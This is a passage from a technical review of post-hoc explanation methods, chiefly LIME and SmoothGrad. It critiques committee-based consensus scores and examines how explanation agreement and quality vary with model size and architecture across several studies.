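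Ratios between SmoothGrad scores are misleading for the same reason. AlexNet, an early and much less accurate network, scores 0.021, just over half of DenseNet161's score. Converting the scores back into distances, as if each average came from a single image, puts AlexNet only about 9% further from the consensus than DenseNet161.

### The scores and accuracy

Li and colleagues started with just over 100 public ImageNet models. They excluded some very large ones to save computation, and any that didn't take images of 224 by 224 pixels, because LIME's patches would not have lined up. This left 81 models. For a second committee, they trained 85 models further on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 kinds of birds, with the same settings for all. On one graphics processor, LIME took about 15 seconds per image for each model, and SmoothGrad took about 3 seconds. Explaining one photograph for all 81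 models with LIME therefore takes about 20 minutes.

The table shows Pearson correlations across the models on each committee.

| Committee | LIME score and accuracy | SmoothGrad score and accuracy | LIME score and SmoothGrad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 ImageNet models | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.825 |
| 85 bird models | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.854 |

Smaller committees of about 20 models gave similar results with LIME: 0.95 for cars, 0.88 for flowers and 0.91 for food. The pattern is less clear among the best models, and Li and colleagues note that it disappears within the ResNet family.

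### The average map and the outline of the bird

People have outlined the bird in every CUB photograph, so Li and colleagues could measure how well each heatmap matched the outline. They used *average precision*, which is high when the pixels inside the outline are brighter than those outside it.

The consensus matched the outlines better than any individual model did. With LIME it scored 0.704, against 0.643 for the best single model, and with SmoothGrad it scored 0.818, against 0.798. In tests with LIME, committees of about 15 models did nearly as well as all 85.

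Averaging explanations across models probably helps because it reduces noise that differs between models and combines the parts of the object that each model uses. If one model relies on the beak, another on the wing and a third on the tail, the average covers most of the bird, although no model uses all of it. A match with the bird's outline therefore suggests that the averaged explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to any one model.

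Li and colleagues describe the consensus as an explanation of the data rather than of a model. They write the importance of features $f$ as

$$p(f) = \int p(f \mid M)\, p(M)\, dM,$$

which averages over models $M$ in the way one averages over an unknown quantity in statistics. But $p(M)$ is then the mix of models that happened to be on a public download page, which isn't a property of the data.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier result by Shaikhina and colleagues that if an attribution method is linear in the model, averaging the models' attributions gives the same answer as explaining the average of the models. SmoothGrad is linear in this sense, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. LIME is too, if it uses the same masks for every model. A plain average of the maps would therefore be an ordinary explanation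 of an ensemble that averages the models' outputs. This holds only loosely for the published consensus because of the squaring and rescaling.

A map that covers the object can be useful even if it is not faithful. *Distilling Ensemble of Explanations for Weakly-Supervised Pre-Training of Image Segmentation Models* (2022) averaged SmoothGrad maps from 15 models for every ImageNet training image and treated the brightest tenth of the pixels as a rough outline of the object. It then used these outlines instead of hand-drawn labels to train networks to find object boundaries.

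### Ranking models alike is not agreeing about an image

The correlation of 0.825 is between two lists of 81 model scores. It doesn't measure agreement between the explanation methods, because the calculation never compares a LIME map with a SmoothGrad map.

We can learn little about the maps from the correlation of 0.825. If we mirrored every SmoothGrad map from left to right, the SmoothGrad consensus would be mirrored too, and each map would be exactly as far from it as before. All 81 scores, and therefore the correlation, would stay the same, even though the maps would now highlight the wrong side of every photograph.

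In an invented example with the same structure, four models label the husky in the snow, and each attribution divides ten points among the head, body, snow and trees, in that order. The SmoothGrad attributions are the LIME ones with the points for head and body swapped, and those for snow and trees swapped. To keep the arithmetic simple, both methods use a plain average and cosine similarity.

| Model | LIME | SmoothGrad | Committee score (same for both methods) | Method agreement | Chance level of agreement |
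|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 7, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| B | 6, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 6, 1, 2 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| C | 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| D | 1, 1, 7, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The committee scores from LIME and SmoothGrad have a correlation of exactly 1. But for every model, its LIME and SmoothGrad maps agree less than they would if we shuffled one of them at random.

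The correlation of 0.825 means that a model with unusual LIME maps tends to have unusual SmoothGrad maps. Much of this may come from accuracy, which correlates with both scores. If we remove the linear effect of accuracy using the published correlations, the correlation between the two scores falls from 0.825 to 0.52 on ImageNet and from 0.854 to 0.28 on the birds. Among the 51 ImageNet models with an accuracy of at least 75%, the unadjusted correlation is 0.66.

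A model's rank can differ greatly between explanation methods. EfficientNetB0, a compact network, ranks 75th of 81 with LIME and 26th with SmoothGrad, while DPN68 drops from joint sixth with LIME to joint 64th with SmoothGrad. Someone using the score to choose between the two would pick DPN68 with LIME and EfficientNetB0 with SmoothGrad.

Li and colleagues also use the correlation between the two scores to answer an objection to their study, that the explanation methods may be wrong. They argue that LIME and SmoothGrad are "(almost) trustworthy" because they led to the same conclusions. This doesn't follow, since the mirrored maps' scores would match LIME's just as well. The bird outlines are better evidence, because both averages lie mostly on the bird and so must overlap to some extent. But LIME and SmoothGrad could still highlight different parts of the bird for any given model, and Li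 and colleagues report no score that compares the two maps of one model on one image.

### Does a high score mean an interpretable model?

Li and colleagues suggest that the score may also be related to how interpretable a model is. They compared it with two other measures on five networks.

*Network Dissection* (2017) searches a network for units that respond to a recognisable concept. It uses a dataset in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours pixel by pixel, and counts the units whose active regions overlap with one of these labels.

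The second was a small user study with about thirty people. Each participant saw LIME or SmoothGrad maps from two of the five networks, without knowing which networks, and chose the one that better revealed the model's reasoning. A network got three points when it was preferred and one point for a tie. The last row of the table adds ImageNet accuracy.

| | DenseNet161 | ResNet152 | VGG16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
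|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| User study, score | 1.715 | 1.625 | 1.585 | 1.170 | 0.840 |
| LIME consensus score | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.594 |
| SmoothGrad consensus score | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 77.6% | 71.4% | 72.6% | 57.5% |

The consensus scores rank the five networks in the same order as the user study. Network Dissection gives the same order except that it swaps the first two, which Li and colleagues attribute to the consensus score comparing maps of the input while Network Dissection counts units inside the network. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match Network Dissection this closely, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to luck.

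Accuracy is a more likely confounder. Ranking the networks by accuracy gives the same order as the user study, except that VGG16 and GoogLeNet are swapped. With only five networks, ranging from 57.5% to 78.1% accuracy, we can't tell whether the consensus score measures interpretability or just separates more accurate networks from less accurate ones.

The match with Network Dissection also depends on how detected concepts are counted. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, ranks architectures by the number of different concepts their units detect, which puts ResNet first and VGG third. VGG comes first when the count is expressed as a share of all units. The paper favors the plain count because it better reflects how many concepts a network covers. That choice is reasonable, but the match with the consensus scores would be much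 worse if the share were used instead.

The user study is also limited, because it could measure only how plausible the maps were, and it used the same kinds of maps that the consensus scores are computed from. On the bird photographs, a model's consensus score correlates at 0.89 (LIME) and 0.91 (SmoothGrad) with how well its maps match the outline of the bird. If people prefer maps that cover the object, they will prefer models with high consensus scores, whether or not those models are easier to understand.

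A much larger experiment gives a reason to doubt the link. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Their success rate measured how well people could understand the unit, and guessing would give 50%.

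None of the networks did better than GoogLeNet. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and more accurate networks were no easier to understand. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 have LIME consensus scores of 0.858 and 0.843 on ImageNet, far above GoogLeNet's 0.734, but their units were no easier to interpret in this experiment.

This shows that accuracy and at least one kind of interpretability don't always increase together, so a score that closely follows accuracy can't also be a good measure of that kind of interpretability. It doesn't directly refute Li and colleagues, because understanding single units isn't the same as understanding a heatmap. In a similar case from *Network Dissection*, the features of a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet gave the best accuracy at recognising human actions, although the same architecture trained on photographs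 of places had more units that detected distinct objects.

The choice of photographs also limits the claim. ImageNet and CUB images usually have one main object, and Li and colleagues accept that the consensus may not match the outlines in more crowded scenes. It matched only partly in an example they show with several objects. The average could also mix explanations of two different answers. This would happen with the picture of the Labrador with the guitar if some models labeled it "Labrador", others labeled it "electric guitar", and we explained each model's own prediction.

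### Who sits on the committee

A model's consensus score depends on the other models in the committee, so it could change if the committee does. Li and colleagues tested this with 16 ResNet models. They built 20 committees, each containing those 16 and 10 to 20 other models drawn at random, and recomputed the ResNets' scores. The new scores had an average correlation of 0.96 (standard deviation 0.04) with those from the full committee. The result was similar when the committee contained only the 16 ResNets.

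This evidence of stability is weaker than it seems, because the same 16 ResNets made up 44% to 62% of each of the 20 committees, which the paper calls independent. Those ResNets are also on the full committee, where 34 of the 81 models have ResNet, ResNeXt or Res2Net in their names. A stricter test would score the ResNets against the 47 models outside these families, and then against a second committee that shares no members with the first.

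A model's score could depend heavily on which architectures are in the committee. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* trained ten versions of each of six architectures to predict how authentic people would find an image. LIME maps from versions of the same architecture had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88, but maps from different architectures mostly had little in common. Some of the similarity within an architecture arose because only the last layers of each network were retrained. Still, if related networks have similar maps, a committee with many of them will have a consensus close to their maps, and they will score well partly because of their number.

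LIME may also approximate some architectures better than others. In the same study, its linear model accounted for about 43% of the variation in outputs for ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3, and 56% to 60% for the two VGG networks. A network could therefore get a low LIME consensus score because LIME approximated it badly, even if it didn't use unusual features.

In a small committee, a model's own contribution to the average raises its score. Suppose the maps for all the models but one mark only the husky's head, and the last model's map marks only the snow. If the maps are combined by a plain average and compared by cosine similarity, the last model scores 0.24 on a committee of five, 0.07 on a committee of 15 and 0.01 on a committee of 81, although its map doesn't overlap with the others. Li and colleagues recommend 15 models and say that five may be enough. Scoring each model against the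 average of the others would avoid the problem.

More fundamentally, the majority may be wrong. If most of the models had learned to recognise wolves by the snow, the consensus would highlight the snow, and a model that relied on the animal would get a low score.

An accurate model can also be in the minority. Laberge and colleagues trained five small networks on artificial data in which two of the features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had exactly symmetrical roles. At a point where both features had the same value, four of the networks gave $x_2$ more weight and one gave $x_1$ more. The average was 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, although the two should have been equal. The network that gave $x_1$ more weight had the second-lowest error of the five.

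Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only the statements on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. In this case, they would report that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both matter more than the other two features, but wouldn't rank $x_1$ against $x_2$. This is safer than averaging, but their method works only for a few kinds of model, such as linear models and random forests, and not for deep image classifiers.

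### The authors' replies and the two versions of the paper

Li and colleagues acknowledge that using only well-known, high-performing models in the committees could bias the results, but reply that people would usually choose these models anyway. That defence is fair for comparing popular networks, but less helpful for interpreting the score of a new network with a different design. Neither committee included very large models or transformers, which Li and colleagues leave for future work. They also warn that a committee with many randomly guessing models would produce a featureless consensus.

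The 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal version have the same committees and the same main results, but Li and colleagues changed their claims. In the preprint, they wrote that the score "coincidentally correlates" with interpretability, and in the journal version that it "potentially correlates". In both versions, they wrote that the score doesn't measure interpretability directly, but also that the user study confirms the score can approximate it. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the first.

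Other changes in the journal version weaken some claims and play down a limitation. The preprint called LIME and SmoothGrad trustworthy, without the "almost", and didn't give the size of the user study. The journal version calls the study small and its ranking only "roughly valid". The preprint also said that using only well-known models "certainly would bring some bias", while the journal version says "probably" and adds that this wouldn't cause many problems in practice. Both versions use the same five networks as evidence on interpretability.

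## How scores change with model size and architecture

Few studies have measured how agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad changes with model size. Most of the evidence on size is about how similar different models' heatmaps are, or how well one method's heatmaps do in a test. Both can change independently of the agreement between methods. For example, as a network grows, its heatmaps could mark the object better while LIME and SmoothGrad agree less.

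### Method agreement in simple and complex models

Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on different types of model rather than different sizes of one type. On tabular data, disagreement among their six methods was either similar for a logistic regression and a neural network or stronger for the network, across all their scores and numbers of top features. For COMPAS, the logistic regression has eight parameters and the network, with four hidden layers, has about 20,000. Both models got 84% of the COMPAS test cases right, so accuracy can't explain the difference in disagreement there. On German Credit, the network was less accurate, at 70% against 74% for the logistic regression.

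They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods are more likely to give different false explanations. But some of the pattern follows from the mathematics of logistic regression. If $w$ is the vector of its weights and $p(x)$ the predicted probability, the gradient is

$$\nabla p(x) = p(x)\,(1-p(x))\,w.$$

In a logistic regression, the factor in front of $w$ is positive, so the gradient has the same direction at every input. SmoothGrad therefore ranks the features exactly as the plain gradient does, even with a single noisy copy. A network can equal this perfect agreement but not exceed it.

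Other pairs have no such guarantee. The plain gradient and gradient × input can disagree strongly about a linear model, because only gradient × input depends on the feature's value. Since the comparison includes both kinds of pair, one would expect "similar or stronger" disagreement.

More disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean more false explanations. For the saturated function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, SmoothGrad and masking gave different numbers that were both correct. The methods can differ more in this way when the model has more curvature.

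The number of parameters affects agreement only through its effect on the shape of the function. A network with 20,000 parameters that is nearly linear around the cases being explained would behave much like the logistic regression. The training penalty that Jukić and colleagues tried is good evidence for this, since it raised agreement on DistilBERT without changing the model's size. DistilBERT had much lower agreement than the BiLSTM in Neely and colleagues' tests, but the two models differ in design and pretraining as well as size.

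Krishna and colleagues found similar levels of disagreement between LIME and KernelSHAP for random forests and gradient-boosted trees, with 50 trees in each. They compared only these two methods because the other four need gradients.

### Committee scores within one family

Li and colleagues use committee scores to compare models, and they list a score for every network, so we can see how the score changes as a design grows. The table gives a smaller and a larger member of each of six families. Each number after a family's name is the network's width or number of layers.

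| Family | ImageNet accuracy | LIME score, ImageNet | SmoothGrad score, ImageNet | LIME score, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2, 0.25× → 2× width | 50.7% → 73.8% | 0.636 → 0.816 | 0.023 → 0.032 | 0.687 → 0.806 |
| MobileNetV2, 0.25× → 2× width | 53.4% → 74.4% | 0.650 → 0.840 | 0.022 → 0.035 | 0.670 → 0.851 |
| DenseNet, 121 → 264 layers | 75.5% → 76.1% | 0.859 → 0.841 | 0.038 → 0.038 | 0.848 → 0.868 |
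| DPN, 68 → 131 layers | 76.6% → 80.2% | 0.849 → 0.833 | 0.030 → 0.033 | 0.849 → 0.868 |
| HRNet, W32 → W64 | 78.1% → 78.4% | 0.845 → 0.799 | 0.038 → 0.034 | 0.836 → 0.838 |
| ResNet-vd, 34 → 200 layers | 75.7% → 79.3% | 0.802 → 0.790 | 0.033 → 0.030 | 0.833 → 0.861 |

In the two families of very small networks, the score rises steeply with size, but so does accuracy. The smallest ShuffleNet is wrong about half the time, and a network that can't recognise the object will often have an unusual heatmap. Once accuracy passes about 75%, the LIME score on ImageNet falls with size in all four families.

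HRNet comes closest to a comparison at equal accuracy. Its smaller and larger versions differ in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but the larger one's LIME score is 0.046 lower, and the score falls at every step from W32 through W40, W44 and W48 to W64. The results on bird photographs don't support the idea that large networks rely on less common features, because the same two HRNet versions score 0.836 and 0.838 there, and the larger DenseNet, DPN and ResNet-vd models all score higher than the smaller ones.

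With SmoothGrad, the effect of size on ImageNet scores also varies by architecture. Scores fall with size for HRNet and ResNet-vd, rise for DPN and hardly change for DenseNet. So size has no consistent effect on committee scores once accuracy is fairly high, at least for the networks on these committees, which left out the very large ones.

Li and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and the LIME score disappears within the ResNet family, even when the committee consists of only the family's 16 members. They attribute such local exceptions especially to extremely large models. Another possible reason, based on their numbers, is that the family mixes different designs. Only five of the 16 are plain ResNets, and most of the others use a modified design with "vd" in its name.

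| LIME score on ImageNet | 18 layers | 34 | 50 | 101 | 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| ResNet-vd | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.831 | 0.810 | 0.793 |

The modified network scores lower than the plain ResNet at every depth. At 152 layers the gap is 0.053, larger than the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the plain ResNets, even though the modified network is more accurate (80.1% against 77.6%). Plotting the two designs together can hide the pattern among the plain ResNets, whose scores rise with accuracy up to 50 layers and then level off.

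The gap may come more from training than from design. On the bird images, where all the networks had the same final training, the gap shrinks to 0.008 at 152 layers, and the modified network scores higher at 34 layers.

### Larger language models under a deletion test

*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) applied LIME to four sizes of the language model DeBERTaV3, from 22 million to 304 million parameters. On the MNLI and e-SNLI datasets, the model judges whether one sentence implies another. On CoS-e, it answers commonsense questions by choosing among five options.

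They explained 100 examples from each dataset and scored the explanations for faithfulness and plausibility. The faithfulness score was comprehensiveness (the loss from deleting the top-ranked words), averaged over deleting 10%, 30% and 50% of the words. The plausibility score was the overlap (Jaccard index) between LIME's top words and those that human annotators highlighted.

| | Extra small | Small | Base | Large |
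|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, MNLI | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| Comprehensiveness, CoS-e | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| Overlap with people, e-SNLI | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Overlap with people, CoS-e | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| Accuracy, CoS-e | 33.1% | 33.6% | 35.9% | 37.8% |

The largest model has the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets. If we treat the samples as independent, its score is about three standard errors above the smallest model's on CoS-e, but only 1.6 above on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MNLI.

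Even the clear result on CoS-e may come from differences in model confidence rather than from LIME. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's starting probability, so a more confident model can score higher. If one model's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.20 and another's from 0.90 to 0.30, both lose two thirds of their confidence, but their scores are 0.40 and 0.60. Dividing each drop by the starting probability would show how much of the increase in scores remains after adjusting for confidence.

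The overlap between LIME's choices and people's stayed flat, but it was well above what random choices would produce. People highlighted on average 19% of the words in e-SNLI and 26% in CoS-e, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by roughly 0.10 and 0.15.

Heyen and colleagues infer that LIME is somewhat misaligned with what the models do internally, because the models became more accurate but the overlap between LIME's explanations and human ones didn't improve. This assumes that a more accurate model relies more on the words people highlight. Larger models may instead use cues that people don't mark, in which case a faithful explanation wouldn't necessarily overlap more with the human one.

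They also point out a weakness in the deletion test. When two sentences are unrelated, the right answer is "neutral", and deleting words usually leaves them unrelated. The probability of "neutral" then barely falls, however good the explanation is. Neutral pairs did get lower scores, so they are cautious about their finding that faithfulness rises with model size.

### Larger vision models and annotated regions

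In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) found that model size made no consistent difference to heatmaps. They tested 11 networks: ResNets from 18 to 101 layers, DenseNets from 121 to 201, and two Vision Transformers with 86 million and 303 million parameters. The images were photographs of cats and dogs, chest X-rays from a COVID dataset, and chest X-rays showing collapsed lungs, all with the relevant region outlined. They used five explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, but neither LIME nor SmoothGrad.

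One of their two measures is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outlined region, counting as many pixels as the region contains. The other, Dual-Polarity Precision, also checks whether negative attributions fall outside the region. They compared network sizes separately for each combination of measure, method, dataset and network family, making 90 comparisons. In 48 of these, the differences weren't statistically significant. The largest network scored highest in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31.

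These counts don't show that small networks have better heatmaps. In a family of four, three networks are smaller than the largest, so a smaller one is more likely to win by chance. If the winner of each significant comparison were random, the largest network would win about 14 of the 42, or slightly fewer allowing for ties, which is close to the 11 it did win. The differences were also mostly negligible or small.

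Nearly all the networks in this study classified the cat and dog images and the COVID images almost perfectly, so differences in accuracy can't have hidden much of an effect of size, as they could have in the language-model study. Seven of the networks were also trained from scratch in the same way.

Its main weakness is that many heatmaps were barely better than chance, which makes any effect of model size or architecture hard to detect. The outlined region covers 29.7% of the average pet photograph, so a random heatmap would score about 0.30 on the first measure. The gradient-based maps scored between 0.32 and 0.37. For the images of collapsed lungs, where the region covers 1.4% of the image, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.03.

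Cedro and Chlebus recognise that methods with signed attributions score close to the chance level of 0.5 on Dual-Polarity Precision. For Grad-CAM, which has only positive values, they give a chance level of 0, which seems too low. A random positive map puts 29.7% of its weight inside the average pet, which gives a score of about 0.15. The smaller Vision Transformer's score of 0.155 is therefore close to chance, even though it is well above 0.

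### From convolutional networks to transformers

Architecture seems to matter more than size, although the two are hard to separate. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, scored 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using photographs from ImageNet. One network was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The others were transformers or hybrids. A standard Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Swin restricts attention to windows, and EfficientViT uses "linear" attention, which needs less computation.

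LIME and SmoothGrad were scored separately, and their maps were never compared with each other. In the Pointing Game, a map counts as a hit if its brightest pixel lies in a box around the object. Max-Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so a lower score means a more stable map.

| Network | LIME hits | SmoothGrad hits | Minimum share of images where only one hits | LIME sensitivity | SmoothGrad sensitivity |
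|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3% | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 2% | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 7% | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 6% | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.80 | 0.70 | 10% | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 2% | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 12% | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 2% | 1.63 | 0.30 |

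The fourth column is a new calculation. If SmoothGrad hits the box on 92% of the images and LIME on 80%, SmoothGrad hits and LIME misses on at least 12% of them. The methods could disagree more often than this, because both could also hit the box on the same image but at opposite ends of the object. The box is so large that a random point lands in it about 60% of the time.

The sensitivity columns are more useful for planning a comparison. LIME's maps are less stable than SmoothGrad's on every network, and they are 2.4 times as sensitive on MaxViT as on ResNet-50. This may well lower LIME's agreement with SmoothGrad on MaxViT, even if the two methods' long-run averages are as similar there as on ResNet-50.

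Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network and compared the rankings. The average Spearman correlation between two networks was 0.35, where unrelated rankings would give 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer, it was 0.17, so a method's good results on ResNet-50 are weak evidence that it will do well on a transformer. These correlations compare rankings of test results, not heatmaps, so they are different from method agreement and committee scores.

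Grad-CAM shows the clearest effect of architecture. Its hit rate was 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, lower than a randomly chosen point would score. Linear attention appears to spread out the late-layer features that Grad-CAM uses to make its map. These features vary about half as much across the image in EfficientViT as in Swin, and the map's peak often misses the object.

The benchmark doesn't show which network's explanations are most faithful. Every method scored between −0.07 and 0.09 on its main measure of faithfulness, the correlation between attributions and changes in output, and there was no statistically significant difference between the methods.

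The eight networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size varies along with design. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a comparison at equal size to future work. EfficientViT is the only design with two sizes, 9 million and 24 million. From the smaller to the larger, the plain gradient's hit rate fell from 0.86 to 0.66, LIME's rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and SmoothGrad's stayed at 0.92.

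That pair is weak evidence, because the scores may come from far fewer than the stated 1,000 photographs. Of the 33 Pointing Game scores for MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs, 32 are an even number of hundredths. That would be very unlikely with 1,000 photographs, but 50 would produce it because each photograph would change the hit rate by 0.02. With 50 photographs, a hit rate of 0.80 has a standard error of nearly 0.06.

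### Same predictions, different kinds of model

Two models that make the same predictions can also have different attributions, because different types of model divide credit among features differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared attributions between models, rather than between explanation methods, on 24 datasets. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type and much less between models of different types, such as trees and linear models, even when the models' predictions were identical.

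Suppose two features are exact copies of each other. A linear model with a ridge penalty gives each half the weight, while a decision tree splits on one and ignores the other. The two models can make the same predictions, but their attributions, (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Attributions from two ridge regressions would agree perfectly, because both models split the weight equally.

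Thackshanaramana also argues theoretically that the gap between types persists when the outcome depends on interactions between features. Image classifiers seem to behave similarly. In the study of image authenticity, LIME maps were similar within an architecture and mostly unrelated between architectures.

We can't tell from any of this whether LIME and SmoothGrad agree about any one model. They could agree perfectly about the ridge regression and also about a smooth network that relies on only one of the two features.

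### What else changes when a model grows

The table lists what each study compared and whether something other than size or architecture could explain its result.

| Study | What it compares | What varies | Similar accuracy? | Same training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | methods | type of model | yes, on COMPAS | yes |
| Li and colleagues | models | size and architecture | no | yes, but not always the same settings |
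| Heyen and colleagues | LIME with people and a deletion test | size | no | yes, for the final training |
| Cedro and Chlebus | heatmaps with outlined regions | size and architecture | mostly, on two of three datasets | yes, for seven of 11 networks |
| Nishankar and colleagues | heatmaps with objects | architecture and size | not matched | not controlled |
| Thackshanaramana | models | type of model | yes | yes |

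**Accuracy and confidence.** Larger networks are often more accurate and more confident, which makes saturation more likely. Agreement could therefore fall as networks grow because more of the test images become easy for them, like the easy texts in Jukić and colleagues' tests.

**Training data.** Cedro and Chlebus compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet. On the pet photographs, the share of Grad-CAM's top pixels inside the animal was 0.373 for the network trained from scratch and 0.458 for the pretrained one. Among the ResNets trained from scratch, the share ranged only from 0.360 to 0.411, although the largest has nearly four times as many parameters as the smallest. Across all datasets and methods, however, the pretrained network did better in only 15 of the 30 significant comparisons.

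A Vision Transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 squares. If LIME cuts the same image into 72 superpixels, the average superpixel has an area of less than three squares, and its irregular edge runs through several more. Masking it leaves many squares part photograph and part fill colour. A convolutional network has no such grid, so the same masked images may be stranger inputs for the transformer than for the convolutional network.

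**Noise and sampling budgets.** The same SmoothGrad settings can have different effects on two networks. Suppose a model's output along one feature is a straight line with a small ripple,

$$f(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(\omega x),$$

where a larger $\omega$ means a finer ripple. The gradient is $1 + 0.1\,\omega \cos(\omega x)$. Averaging over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple's part by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, so SmoothGrad removes fine ripples and keeps coarse ones. For $x = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, the results are:

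| Ripple | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Standard error with 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, $\omega = 5$ | 1.50 | 1.38 | 0.02 |
| Fine, $\omega = 20$ | 3.00 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

Fifty copies are plenty for the first model but leave an error of 20% for the second. If larger networks fit finer detail, their SmoothGrad maps would be noisier for a fixed number of copies and would agree less with LIME. The opposite would happen if larger networks were smoother. LIME has the same problem, because its error depends on how much the output varies between masked images. Giving every network the same number of samples therefore doesn't make their explanations equally precise.

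### A direct test

A test of whether size affects LIME–SmoothGrad agreement would have to vary size and hold the rest as constant as possible. The following design does this with networks that are small enough to train in about an hour each:

1. **Train one family at several sizes.** ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers would do, with the same data and settings and at least three training runs per size. Without repeated runs, an unusual network could look like an effect of size.
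2. **Match accuracy.** Save each network at several points during training, and compare sizes at points where they are equally accurate. Report the fully trained networks as well, since those are the ones people use.
3. **Match the photographs.** Use only photographs that every network classifies correctly, group them by confidence, and explain the logit of the same class with both methods.
4. **Fix the superpixels.** Segment each photograph once, and use the same patches and fill colour for every network. Multiply SmoothGrad's values by the difference between pixel and fill, and add them up within those patches.
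5. **Measure the noise.** Run both methods five times on every network and work out a separate noise ceiling for each. Repeat the comparison with noise levels from 5% to 20%.
6. **Include untrained networks.** Compute the same score for a network of each size with random weights, since depth alone might change how similar the two maps are.

The fifth step can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, the observed agreement falls as the network grows:

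| Network | Observed correlation | LIME reliability | SmoothGrad reliability | Noise ceiling | Observed ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Large | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

LIME is noisier on the large network, which lowers the agreement scores in the first column even though the underlying agreement between the methods is slightly higher. Taking more LIME samples for that network would close most of the gap.

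Cedro and Chlebus have already used a suitable set-up. They trained these four ResNets three times each on the pet photographs, and all four sizes performed almost perfectly. Their test set has about 739 images, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 between two networks 80% of the time if scores vary between images as much as they did between defendants on COMPAS (a standard deviation of 0.35). At the average speeds that Nishankar and colleagues measured, five LIME runs on every image for all 12 networks would take about 18 hours on one graphics processor. SmoothGrad would take about 15 minutes.

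The pets task would be a convenient start but not a sufficient test. It is easy enough that all the networks have similar accuracy, but this also makes saturation likely at every size, so agreement could be low throughout. Testing a harder task would require the saved networks from the second step.

ResNets don't differ only in size either. Between 34 and 50 layers, the building block changes, while the number of parameters grows only from 21 million to 24 million. A family that changes only in width, such as MobileNetV2, avoids this problem. Vision Transformers would need to be tested next, because a trend among convolutional networks might not hold for models that process the image as a grid of patches.

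If agreement still fell with size after all this, recording how well LIME's linear model fits each network and how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an input would help explain why. If networks with similar values on both measures had similar agreement whatever their size, the cause would be the shape of the function rather than the number of parameters, and a small network with a strongly curved function should also have low agreement.
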